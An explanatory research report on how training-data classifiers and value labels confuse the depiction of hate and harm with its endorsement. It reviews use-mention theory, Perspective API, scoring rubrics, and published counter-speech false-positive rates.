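# Depiction versus endorsement in value labeling of training data

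## What separates depicting a wrong from endorsing it, and why do classifiers confuse them?

Value labeling means recording what is morally wrong or harmful in a text. Developers of language models label their training data because much of it comes from the open web, and some of it is hateful, violent or criminal. They can then remove such text, keep it, rewrite it or mark it with a warning. Many value labels record only that a wrong appears in a text, not whether the author promotes, reports, imagines or condemns it.

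Depiction means showing, quoting, reporting or imagining a wrong without thereby approving of it. Endorsement means approving of the wrong, promoting it or urging it. A text's stance is its attitude toward the wrong it contains, which can be endorsing, neutral, condemning or unclear. A history of a massacre and a pamphlet calling for one can share most of their vocabulary and have opposite stances.

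### Training text and its labels

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a large corpus such as FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. In post-training, they train it further for the behaviour they want, such as answering questions and refusing dangerous requests. Value labels matter most in pretraining text, and there is far too much of it for people to read. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) filtered 600 billion tokens.

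So developers use a classifier, a program that assigns a text a category or a score, here for toxicity or harm. They pick a threshold and treat every text that scores above it as harmful. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Google and DeepMind have both reported scoring pretraining text and dropping what the classifier flagged. A text that the classifier wrongly flags then never reaches the model.

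The alternative to dropping a text is to tag it by writing a value label into the text itself, so that the model trains on both. Maini and colleagues tagged potentially unsafe content by inserting a special marker at random positions, at a rate of 5% of the text's length. A flagged article of 2,000 tokens would carry about 100 markers, regardless of where the offending passage is.

The usual measure of over-flagging is the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags as harmful. Someone has to decide whether a news report of a racist speech is harmless before flagging it can count as a false positive.

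### Use, mention and stance

Philosophers distinguish between using a word to say something and mentioning it to talk about the word itself, which helps with part of this problem. *Echoic Use* illustrates the difference with "Ian went to the bank", which uses "bank" to say where Ian went, and "'Bank' is an ambiguous word", which mentions it. The discussion goes back to Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine in the 1930s and 1940s.

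Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, applied the distinction to harmful text online. They used computational linguist Shomir Wilson's 2010 definition, under which a string of words *t* in a sentence is a mention if *t* refers to some property of *t* itself. That property might be spelling or length, but in arguments about hateful speech it is usually who said the words or whether anyone should say them.

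Mention matters most for counter-speech, which answers hateful or false speech, often by quoting it. A rebuttal usually has to repeat some of what it rebuts. Gligorić and colleagues found that across 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply, the longest shared run of words averaged 3.44 words.

Three words are enough for an illustration. Here is one hateful sentence in five places:

| Setting | Text | Use or mention | Author's stance |
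|---|---|---|---|
| A post | Immigrants are vermin. Send them all back. | Use | Endorsing |
| A news report | Councillor Hale told the rally that immigrants are vermin. | Mention | Neutral |
| A character's speech in a novel | Hale put down the glass. Immigrants are vermin, Hale told them, and nobody at the table looked up. | Use by the character, mention by the novelist | Unclear |
| A rebuttal | "Immigrants are vermin" is what they said about my grandparents, who built half this street. | Mention | Condemning |
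| A victim's testimony | The man followed me off the bus shouting that immigrants are vermin. I was eleven. | Mention | Condemning |

The hateful words are the same in every row, but only the rebuttal has quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues point out that informal writing often lacks them, and many novelists omit them deliberately. The testimony also contains no word of disapproval. Readers infer the condemnation from the situation and the child's age.

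The novel is the hardest row to label because it has two speakers. Hale means the words, but the novelist only attributes them to Hale, and a reader may need another two hundred pages to find out what the novelist thinks of Hale. Fiction can also drop "Hale told them" and present a character's opinion as if it were the narrator's own, which linguists call free indirect report. *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023) groups it with irony, since in both the speaker voices a thought and leaves the hearer to work out that it belongs to someone else.

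A writer can mention hateful words and still endorse them, so a label that records only use or mention can't separate depiction from endorsement. Suppose somebody writes, "As Councillor Hale said, immigrants are vermin. About time." The hateful words are a mention because they are quoted from a named source, but the writer plainly agrees with them.

Sperber and Wilson, the linguists who did most to develop the idea of mention, saw that attitude was a separate matter. (Deirdre Wilson is not the Wilson who wrote the 2010 definition.) *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981) explains irony as echoic mention, in which the speaker echoes a thought, attributes it to someone, and shows an attitude towards it. In irony the speaker rejects the thought, but an echo can carry any attitude. *Irony and relevance* (1998) discusses a boy whose parents are environmental activists and are never at home.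 He remarks that "our home is an environment". He agrees with the thought he echoes and is complaining that his parents don't hold it.

They also argue that attitudes come in indefinitely many shades. Their example is Mark Antony's funeral speech in Shakespeare, where he repeats "Brutus is an honourable man" more ironically each time, and no single repetition turns the praise into an accusation. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous likewise describe a spectrum of distancing attitudes from amused tolerance to outrage, possibly with no sharp line between the ironical ones and the rest. A stance label with four values will therefore have borderline cases however well its author defines the values, which is a good reason to keep "unclear" as one of them.

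Careful researchers can also confuse use with mention. Gligorić and colleagues include, among their examples of misinformation in use, a post reporting that South Africa's chief justice calls the COVID vaccine satanic. The post then describes such ideas as "delusions" spreading through the world. On a plain reading, the poster attributes the claim to someone else and deplores it, which would make the post a condemning mention.

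Stance also differs from intent, which social media platforms base their rules on. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* quotes an Instagram policy under which the platform may allow hate speech that a user shares in order to challenge it, if the user makes that intent clear. Intent is a state of mind, and a short text is often poor evidence of it. Stance is only the attitude that a careful reader can find in the text. A value label for training data can't do much better than record stance, since the labeler can't ask a web page's author what they meant.

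### Where filters lose the stance

The simplest filter is a word list, which flags any text that contains a listed word. Maini and colleagues note that most pretraining datasets go through some rough filtering of this kind, by bad words or by web address. "Immigrants are vermin" contains no swear word or slur, so an ordinary list would pass all five texts in the table, including the post. If the developer adds "vermin" to the list, the filter flags all five, along with pest-control pages that use the word. The filter can't take stance into account because it ignores everything except the matching word.

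Lists of phrases are more specific but have the same weakness. Maini and colleagues compiled phrases for 14 categories of harm, with entries such as "mass shooting", "mob lynching" and "money laundering", which newspapers use as much as criminals do. They used the list to estimate how much harmful content a corpus contains, but noted that the count should not fall to zero even in text they had rewritten to be safe, because explaining a sensitive subject requires naming it.

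A sentence scorer replaces the list with a statistical model that takes in a short text and returns a number. The best-known scorer is Perspective API, a free service that Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as December 31, 2026. The scores will outlast the service because researchers have built them into datasets, benchmarks and training corpora. Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that used Perspective to filter pretraining data.

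Jigsaw's service scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is uncivil or unreasonable and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. The definition doesn't include the comment's stance towards a wrong. Hartmann and colleagues add that the people who labelled the training examples used a looser rule, under which either rudeness or the expected effect on readers was enough. The service also scores each text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, so the same words get the same score wherever they appear. It processes only the first 501 characters, or about 85 words. If a rebuttal opens with a quotation longer than that, the score comes from the quotation alone.

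Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half not, and no real corpus looks like that. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in such a set, it would mean a much lower chance in a corpus where one text in a hundred is toxic. A 70% chance in the balanced set is odds of 7:3, so the evidence in the text favours toxicity by a factor of about 2.33. In the other corpus, that factor raises the odds from 1:99 to 2.33:99, which is a chance of about 2.3%. Researchers have often used 0.7 as the cut-off, but in this example nearly 98 of every 100 texts that score exactly 0.7 would be harmless.

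Web pages are much longer than sentences, and many scoring models accept only a limited length. The usual remedy is to cut the page into chunks, score each one and combine the scores. For their embedding-based classifiers Maini and colleagues took the highest chunk score as the score of the whole text. To see what this rule does, take a 3,000-word article about Councillor Hale's trial for inciting violence, cut into six chunks of 500 words and scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe):

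| Chunk | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The charge and the court | 0 |
| 2 | Hale's career | 0 |
| 3 | The rally, with the sentence quoted | 5 |
| 4 | Injuries to two bystanders | 1 |
| 5 | The judge's condemnation of the speech | 0 |
| 6 | Reactions in the town | 0 |

The chunk scores average 1, but the article takes the highest one, so three words out of 3,000 give it a 5. A post that says only that immigrants are vermin and should go gets the same score. The judge's condemnation is in chunk 5, so it can't affect the score of chunk 3, and under the highest-score rule no chunk can lower the article's score.

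The rule also makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks and the errors are independent, a harmless text of ten chunks has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and one of fifty chunks has a 64% chance. Real errors within a text tend to be correlated, which lowers these figures, but the risk still rises with length. Histories, novels and court judgments are long and often depict wrongdoing.

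The classifier that does the scoring is often small because it has to run over billions of pages. Typically, an embedding model turns the text into a vector *v*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of those numbers, *w*ₖ·*v* + *b*ₖ, for each possible score *k* and picks the score with the largest sum. The weights are learned from examples that people or larger models have labelled.

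Those examples can leave out stance. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* describes how annotation reduces complex intent to a class such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". It reports that ToxicBERT, a widely available classifier of this type, flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. The documentation for Detoxify, the open-source package that includes ToxicBERT, warns that the package scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

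The choice of training examples also matters. Maini and colleagues describe one training mixture that combines 9,000 toxic examples, from the forum 4chan, a machine-generated hate speech dataset and a set of toxic comments, with 30,000 mostly harmless pages from FineWeb. In a mixture like that, hateful vocabulary appears mostly in texts that use it in earnest, so a classifier can do well by learning the vocabulary and ignoring stance. Small classifiers don't always fail this way, though. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) reports that a simple word-based model was consistent on about four pairs in five even when the slurs in a set of misogynistic posts and rebuttals were hidden, so that only the surrounding words could separate them.

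Developers also deliberately bias these classifiers towards flagging. Because harmful pages are rare, Maini and colleagues gave errors on unsafe examples extra weight in training, with a weight of 100 for their larger embedding models, including the one they released. With only two classes, safe and unsafe, that weighting makes it optimal to flag any text whose chance of being unsafe is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. They then took the higher of two scores, one from an embedding-based classifier and one from a language model, so a false alarm from either was enough. This makes sense for their aim of keeping harmful text out of the safest portion of the corpus, but it makes false alarms more likely for texts that even slightly resemble harmful ones, and quotations of hate speech resemble it closely.

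### A rubric that scores subjects

The last kind of filter is a general language model that is given the text and written instructions for judging it. It is the only one of these filters that could apply a rule about stance simply because somebody wrote the rule down. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models for screening text, take their definition of harm from such instructions at the time of use. Hartmann and colleagues observe that this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition.

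Maini and colleagues published theirs in full. The model is to assess whether a text suits public use, educational settings and general audiences, and to give it the highest score for which it meets any criterion. In outline:

| Score | What earns it | Wording that bears on stance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No violence, adult themes or references to illegal activity | None |
| 1 | Mild profanity, alcohol, casual mention of stressful topics | None |
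| 2 | Brief mention of political or religious beliefs or controversy; mild unqualified advice | None |
| 3 | Brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime; depictions of moderate violence; stereotypes | Prejudiced remarks "without aggressive intent" |
| 4 | Detailed references to illegal activity; extremist beliefs; strong slurs aimed at people | "Encouraging" self-harm or violence |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, graphic adult content involving illegal activity | "Promotion or instruction" of harmful acts; calls to action |

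The prompt partly accounts for stance. The model is supposed to consider context and tone, and the upper scores include words such as "encouraging" and "promotion". But these words only add ways for a text to score high, and no line lowers the score of a text that reports or condemns a wrong. A leaflet on preventing suicide has to mention self-harm, which puts it at 3 or above. A careful history of a bank fraud contains detailed references to illegal activity, which is a 4, the same score as encouraging violence. The news report about Councillor Hale could get a 5, because it contains hate speech, or a 3, because the reporter repeats the insult without aggression, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

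The model also returns a short reason, which could have recorded the text's stance, but the sample reasons ("hate speech", "financial advice" and "WMD") are all subjects. In the one worked example, a person calls for the overthrow of the government, which is a clear endorsement. There is no example of a text that quotes or argues against such a call.

The omission is odd because the same appendix includes such a rule for the finished models' answers, though not for the training text. Maini and colleagues judged those answers with a prompt from HarmBench, a standard safety test, under which a passage that analyses or discusses a harmful behaviour originating elsewhere does not count as an instance of it.

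The scoring prompt measures suitability for general audiences, which is a legitimate thing to measure. Film ratings do much the same, and a parent may want to know that a film contains violence whether or not the film approves of it. Maini and colleagues also rewrote much of the flagged text because they worried that discarding it would lose knowledge. One of their examples is an archive's caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which describes the picture and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Their pipeline turned it into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child how wrong lynching was. The original caption depicts an atrocity in neutral terms. Its score measures how upsetting the subject is, so a developer would be wrong to read it as a judgement on the text.

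Maini and colleagues are candid about false alarms. While choosing a language model to apply the prompt, they tried several small ones and printed some of the mistakes:

- LLaMA 3.1-8B gave a 4 to a blog post about a student's robotic sunglasses, for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The post opens with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire and about the glowing ball in the sky that sends radiation at us.
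- A smaller LLaMA model gave a 3 to an article on rainfall forecasts for a valley in Canada, for financial advice and harmful activity.
- Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, for illegal activity.

GPT-4o, the larger reference model in these examples, judged all three texts safe. The final scorer combined the larger Qwen 2.5-7B with an embedding-based classifier instead of using these small models, but it also gave raised scores to some texts that GPT-4o had scored 0. The small models may have erred partly because they could not reason before answering. They had trouble producing answers in the required format, so the researchers started each answer for them, which left no room for the reasoning needed to work out a text's stance before giving a reason and a score.

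These cases are weak evidence about depiction and endorsement. The worksheets depict no wrong, and in the sunglasses post the model missed a joke. In each case, the model reacted to scattered words and then supplied a grave-sounding reason. A stronger model would probably get all three right, but it would still give the suicide-prevention leaflet a 3, because the prompt requires it. The usual accuracy check would not catch this. Maini and colleagues measured their scorers against GPT-4o-mini's scores under the same prompt. If the prompt puts a news report at 3 and GPT-4o-mini scores it that way, a scorer that also answers 3 counts as correct.

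### Recognition and avoidance

A model might learn recognition or avoidance from labelled text, and the two are easy to confuse. Recognition is the ability to identify harmful text and discuss it accurately. A model that has it can tell that the post about immigrants endorses hatred and that the testimony does not, and can explain the ugly history of calling people vermin. Avoidance is shunning a subject even where discussing it is harmless. A model that has learned avoidance might refuse to summarise Councillor Hale's trial, or to help the child on the bus write a statement for the police.

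If a label gives all five texts the same score, a model can't learn the difference between them from that label. A model trained to avoid whatever gets that score may learn to avoid the testimony as well as the post. Whether models generalise this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how often classifiers make the mistake. Counter-speech is a natural place to start measuring how often they do, because a rebuttal often contains the same words as the speech it answers.

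## How often is counter-speech mistaken for the speech it answers?

Published error rates for counter-speech run from under 2% to over 90%. The rate depends on the classifier, its instructions, and how much of the hateful wording the rebuttal repeats. Most of the figures come from old models, and there seems to be no published test of the strongest 2026 models.

### Short rebuttals that repeat the insult

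For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Several worried about counter-speech. One said that "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and the moderation system will pick it up.

HateCheck consists of 3,728 short English test cases, in 29 groups that each test one ability. Eighteen groups contain hate, and the rest contain harmless sentences that resemble it, including two groups of counter-speech. One has 173 cases that quote the hate they denounce, such as "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." The other has 141 cases that refer to the hate without quoting it, such as "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." Röttger and colleagues kept only cases where at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the intended label.

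They tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two copies of the language model BERT, which they had trained on different collections of labelled tweets:

| Classifier | Wrongly flagged when quoting hate | Wrongly flagged when referring to hate | Hateful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (identity attack score) | 84.4% | 81.6% | 89.5% |
| BERT, first tweet collection | 73.4% | 70.9% | 75.5% |
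| BERT, second tweet collection | 67.1% | 70.2% | 65.5% |
| SiftNinja | 20.2% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

Perspective flagged counter-speech almost as often as it flagged hate, so a flag on these sentences was very weak evidence of stance. SiftNinja looks better in the other columns, but the last column shows that it missed nine-tenths of the hate. It also flagged counter-speech at more than twice the rate it flagged hate.

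This is a stress test, not a sample of real replies. The average case is under nine words, so a quoted insult can take up half the text. Röttger and colleagues point out that a good score would rule out only one particular weakness.

### Replies by experts and social media users

Gligorić and colleagues used longer and more natural replies, each paired with a harmful statement. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation were partly real social media posts and partly written by recruited participants.

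The models had two tasks. The first was to classify a text as using harmful language or mentioning it. The second was the ordinary job of a filter, to decide whether the text is hateful (or, for the other half of the data, misinformation). A model makes a false positive on the first task if it classifies a counter-speech reply as use, and on the second if it classifies the reply as hateful.

Of the three OpenAI models tested on the use-mention task, GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but it mistook mention for use in 20.0% of replies to hate speech and 23.4% of replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5-turbo made that mistake less often, in 6.8% and 8.1% of replies, but it was heavily biased towards "mention" and gave that label to half of the statements that really were misinformation.

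On hate detection, the researchers also tested Perspective and two smaller open classifiers:

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (identity attack score) | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
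| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-4 was better than Perspective on both counts. On misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2% of replies, while a RoBERTa model trained to detect fake news wrongly flagged 97.9%.

The hate figures are rough. The paper gives a margin of five percentage points either way, and the figures are consistent with a test set of only 90 replies, in which GPT-4's 8.9% would be eight replies.

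Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged about 21% of these replies, compared with more than 80% of HateCheck's counter-speech. Differences between the texts probably explain most of the gap, though the version and the cut-off may also have differed. A HateCheck sentence repeats a whole insult and adds a few words of disapproval, while an expert's reply typically borrows three or four words and then argues. A web corpus contains both kinds of rebuttal, but nobody seems to have measured the proportions, so neither figure can be used as the error rate for a whole corpus.

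### Why a reply gets flagged

Gligorić and colleagues argue that models flag counter-speech partly because they mistake mention for use. They found that the two errors tend to occur on the same replies. GPT-4 flagged as harmful 15.8% of the replies it had misread as use, compared with 4.5% of those it had correctly recognised as mentions.

Those numbers combine hate with misinformation. For GPT-4, the evidence for the link comes from misinformation, where the rates were 16.0% and 4.2%. On hate alone, they were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The two groups had about eight false alarms between them, so the test could have detected only a very large effect. An older model, GPT-3.5-instruct, did show a very large effect on hate, with rates of 53.1% and 10.3%.

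Even a solid correlation would not establish the cause, since a confusing reply might produce both errors independently. GPT-4 also correctly judged as harmless about five in six of the replies it had misread as use.

The rate of wrongly flagged replies varied widely with the group under attack. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies to hate against Jews, 4.8% for Muslims and 0.8% for migrants. This partly reflects how sensitive a model is to hate against each group. GPT-3.5-turbo caught 98.1% of hateful statements about Jews and wrongly flagged 14.2% of the replies. For migrants, it caught only 53.6% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. It would be unlikely to flag a rebuttal to "immigrants are vermin", but only because it misses much of the hate against immigrants. A model can still catch most hate without wrongly flagging many replies. For disabled people, GPT-3.5-turbo caught 96.0% of the hate and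 wrongly flagged 4.0% of replies.

The researchers compared the words used in replies to misinformation that the models flagged with those in replies they cleared. "Vaccine", "gene", "mRNA" and "please" were typical of the flagged replies, and "fake", "lying" and "misleading" of the cleared ones. (This follows the paper's discussion; its formula swaps the two sets, apparently by mistake.) A reply that politely explains that mRNA vaccines don't alter DNA is therefore more likely to be flagged than one that calls the story fake news. If the same holds for hate speech, texts that condemn it without saying so, such as the testimony of the child on the bus, are more likely to be flagged than those that condemn it explicitly.

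Quotation marks didn't stop GPT-4 from flagging replies either. Among replies to hate speech, it flagged 28.6% of those with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use quotation marks to distance themselves from especially severe language. That seems plausible, but only about seven replies to hate speech contained quotation marks, so the 28.6% comes from two errors.

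### Prompts that teach the distinction

The same researchers then tried to reduce the errors by changing GPT-4's instructions. The original prompt only defined hateful content. Some new versions added examples of hateful statements and replies to them, or a rule that quoting hate to rebut it isn't hateful. The fullest version combined the definitions of use and mention, the rule, the examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

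| Prompt | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of hate only | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| With the rule | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| Definitions, rule, examples and reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

On misinformation, the fullest prompt cut the false alarm rate from 10.2% to 4.2%, but the share of misinformation caught also fell, from 92.0% to 89.6%. On hate speech, the exact size of the gain is uncertain because the counts are small. The reported 82.61% reduction in false alarms is what a fall from 23 to 4 would give.

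A prompt can reduce false alarms by making a model more discerning or by making it more lenient. GPT-4 still caught almost as much hate, so it seems to have become more discerning. By contrast, the fullest prompt cut GPT-3.5-turbo's false alarms on misinformation by 73%, but the model also caught 27% less of the real misinformation.

It's less clear that GPT-4 learned the use-mention distinction. The prompt included the rule that rebuttals aren't hateful, and a model could follow that rule without understanding quotation more broadly. The rule also doesn't cover a neutral news report or a novel, since neither is rebutting anything. The fullest prompt defines text as hateful when it uses hateful language and doesn't merely mention it. Applied literally, this would clear the supporter who quotes Councillor Hale and adds "About time". Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that harmful content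 might slip through in the form of counter-speech, but their test contained no endorsing quotations, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Tests since 2025

The closest thing to a recent direct test is *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025), which tested only small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5) on HateCheck. The models performed worst on counter-speech, such as sentences that quote a hateful remark and call the speaker a bigot. Llama-3-8B misjudged 93.75% of the counter-speech. Five years earlier, Perspective had misjudged about 83% of HateCheck's counter-speech.

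Llama-3-8B had the best overall HateCheck score of the three models, so even a high average can hide this failure. Melis and colleagues also suspect that its training data included HateCheck, which should have made the test easier.

They found that a better definition in the prompt could help. When they told Mistral that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions don't count as hate, its error rate on a broad group of misleading but harmless sentences fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. But its error rate on hate with disguised spelling rose from 20.8% to 29.2%, so part of the improvement came from Mistral labeling less text as hate in general.

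In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, during 2024. They read a sample of the texts that the services had wrongly flagged and found that 6% to 9% were counter-speech, depending on the service. This share doesn't show how often the services wrongly flag counter-speech, because that rate also depends on how much counter-speech they let through.

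In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested several language models, some built for moderation and some general-purpose, on reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. In a set of 300 posts, one moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would score about 59%. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions.

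Definitions made two other models worse. They improved the results of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, but it gave lower violation scores to derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang concluded that it had not become better at telling them apart. Reclaimed slurs are probably harder to classify than rebuttals, because their meaning depends on who is speaking, which a short post may not reveal. Still, the results are a reason to use both harmful and harmless texts when testing any prompt meant to teach a distinction.

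The most relevant audit of training data is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and ran them through four filters of the kind developers use before pretraining. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. This isn't the error rate for the web as a whole, because there were only two annotators and the researchers oversampled sentences on which their systems disagreed. The researchers didn't count counter-speech separately.

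*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results. To measure the effects of counter-speech, the researchers adapted Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model, to label replies in Reddit hate forums. They gave it each reply with the two comments before it, ran it five times per reply, and accepted a label only if it appeared at least four times. Human readers agreed with 81% of its counter-speech labels and 91% of its hate labels, so at most about 9% of the replies it labeled as hate could have been counter-speech.

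Hickey and colleagues also tried a cheaper approach, using GPT-4o's labels to train a small classifier. When it labelled something as counter-speech, it was right only 26% of the time. That figure is imprecise because the validation sample contained only about two dozen examples of counter-speech, but the small classifier was clearly much worse than GPT-4o.

Large models with sensible instructions probably make this error much less often now. GPT-4's error rate was already below 2% with the best prompt, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. Small models show little sign of improvement, and they matter more for pretraining data.

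### Rebuttals that are themselves abusive

So far, flags on counter-speech have counted as mistakes. That is fair for an expert's careful reply, but people who answer hate online are often rude, and researchers disagree about whether rude replies are counter-speech. In *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2024), Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and found that definitions usually require counter-speech to be non-aggressive, while some classifications list hostile language as one of its types.

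Hickey and colleagues included hostile replies in counter-speech and used Perspective to measure its toxicity in 104 Reddit hate forums. On average, counter-speech was less toxic than hate speech but 88% more toxic than the other replies in those forums. Their examples range from "That's a bit of a generalization, don't you think?" to "ok incel", and include a reply that defends transgender women and calls the other person a dipshit.

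In an appendix, the researchers checked whether Perspective was scoring the hate that these replies quote. When they deleted block quotes, replaced common slurs with the word "person", and scored the counter-speech again, the average score hardly changed.

The check is useful but incomplete. It removed block quotes, which Reddit users formally mark as quotation, but left in paraphrases and quotations inside a sentence. "Immigrants are vermin" contains no slur, and a reply that repeated it in passing would have gone through the check unchanged. The second round of scores also came from Perspective, which struggles with such replies. The researchers also estimate that about one in five of the replies labelled as counter-speech was something else. Much of the hostility is probably real, since a reply like "ok incel" is clearly an insult, but the 88% could be too high.

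Whether a flag is wrong depends on what the label means. A reply that defends transgender women but calls someone a dipshit is uncivil, so a high toxicity score is correct under Jigsaw's definition. A hate label would be wrong, because the reply opposes the hate. A developer who removes all text with a high toxicity score loses the reply whether or not the flag is wrong.

To measure the error properly on real replies, people would have to judge whether each reply is hateful and, separately, whether it is abusive in its own right. None of these tests of counter-speech included both judgments.

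## How do classifiers treat news, history and fiction?

News reports, court records and novels often describe a wrong without comment, so they give a classifier less evidence of the writer's stance than a rebuttal, which opposes the wrong it repeats. In the best study of web pages, most of the classifier's false alarms were pages that merely reported an incident. For historical documents, there are useful examples but few error rates, and nobody seems to have measured how often classifiers wrongly flag novels.

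### Web pages that report a wrong

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of web pages, distinguishes discussing a harm from promoting it. It gives each page one of three labels for each of five kinds of harm. A page is Safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm neutrally or critically, and Toxic if it promotes the harm or explains how to do it. For hate and violence, an encyclopedia's history of American riots is Topical and a page endorsing terrorism is Toxic.

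The Topical label covers both neutral and condemning depiction, and the Toxic label roughly corresponds to endorsement. The definitions fit fiction poorly, though. A murder scene in a novel neither documents violence nor promotes it, so a labeller has to guess which label applies.

To build a test set, the researchers took a million random pages from Common Crawl and had GPT-4o pick out about 50,000 that might involve one of the harms. They chose 491 pages for expert labelling, including some unrelated ones for variety. Two in-house experts labelled every page independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, so people can apply the distinction to whole web pages fairly consistently.

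Mendu and colleagues then wrote a prompt that has GPT-4o apply the labels, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Because GPT-4o is expensive to run over a whole corpus, they also used its labels on about 250,000 pages to train HarmFormer, a much smaller model with 149 million parameters. HarmFormer can read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or perhaps 750 words.

The table shows how well each model finds Toxic pages. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are Toxic, and recall is the share of Toxic pages that the model flags.

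| Kind of harm | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any harm | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

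Both models did well on sexual content, probably because pornography rarely looks like an article about pornography. A report of a hateful speech, by contrast, can contain most of the speech. For every 100 Toxic pages on hate and violence, HarmFormer would flag 44 of them and wrongly flag about 31 other pages.

Most of the HarmFormer false alarms the researchers examined were what they call reporting pages, which relay a hateful statement or a violent incident without justifying it. The news report about Councillor Hale would be one. The researchers don't give a count. They also found that GPT-4o makes the same mistake, so HarmFormer learned from labels that already contained it.

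HarmFormer's scores are harder to interpret than GPT-4o's because HarmFormer was tested against GPT-4o's labels, while GPT-4o was tested against the experts' labels. If GPT-4o wrongly labeled a news report Toxic and HarmFormer correctly did not, the test counted that as a miss by HarmFormer. HarmFormer's real precision on hate and violence could be higher or lower than 0.59.

The prompt also worked much worse on other models. Gemini 2 Flash caught 55% of the Toxic pages, Gemma 2 27B caught 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 caught 3%. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the wording for GPT-4o, so a developer who reuses such a prompt needs to test it again. Perspective, the older toxicity scorer, caught 51% of the Toxic pages with a precision of 0.80. Its main weakness on these pages was missing harm, whereas it flagged nearly all of HateCheck's short sentences.

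### How much of the web depicts harm

Mendu and colleagues also ran the GPT-4o prompt on three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, FineWeb and C4, which is a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl.

| Corpus | Topical, any harm | Toxic, any harm | Topical, hate and violence | Toxic, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 3.44% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| C4 | 6.81% | 2.11% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
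| FineWeb | 10.63% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The cleaned corpora contain a larger share of depictions because quality filters discard many shopping pages and keep news, health and law pages, which discuss harm more often. In FineWeb, Topical pages on hate and violence outnumber Toxic ones by nearly 12 to 1, so a filter that removed every page on these subjects would delete about twelve depictions for each endorsement.

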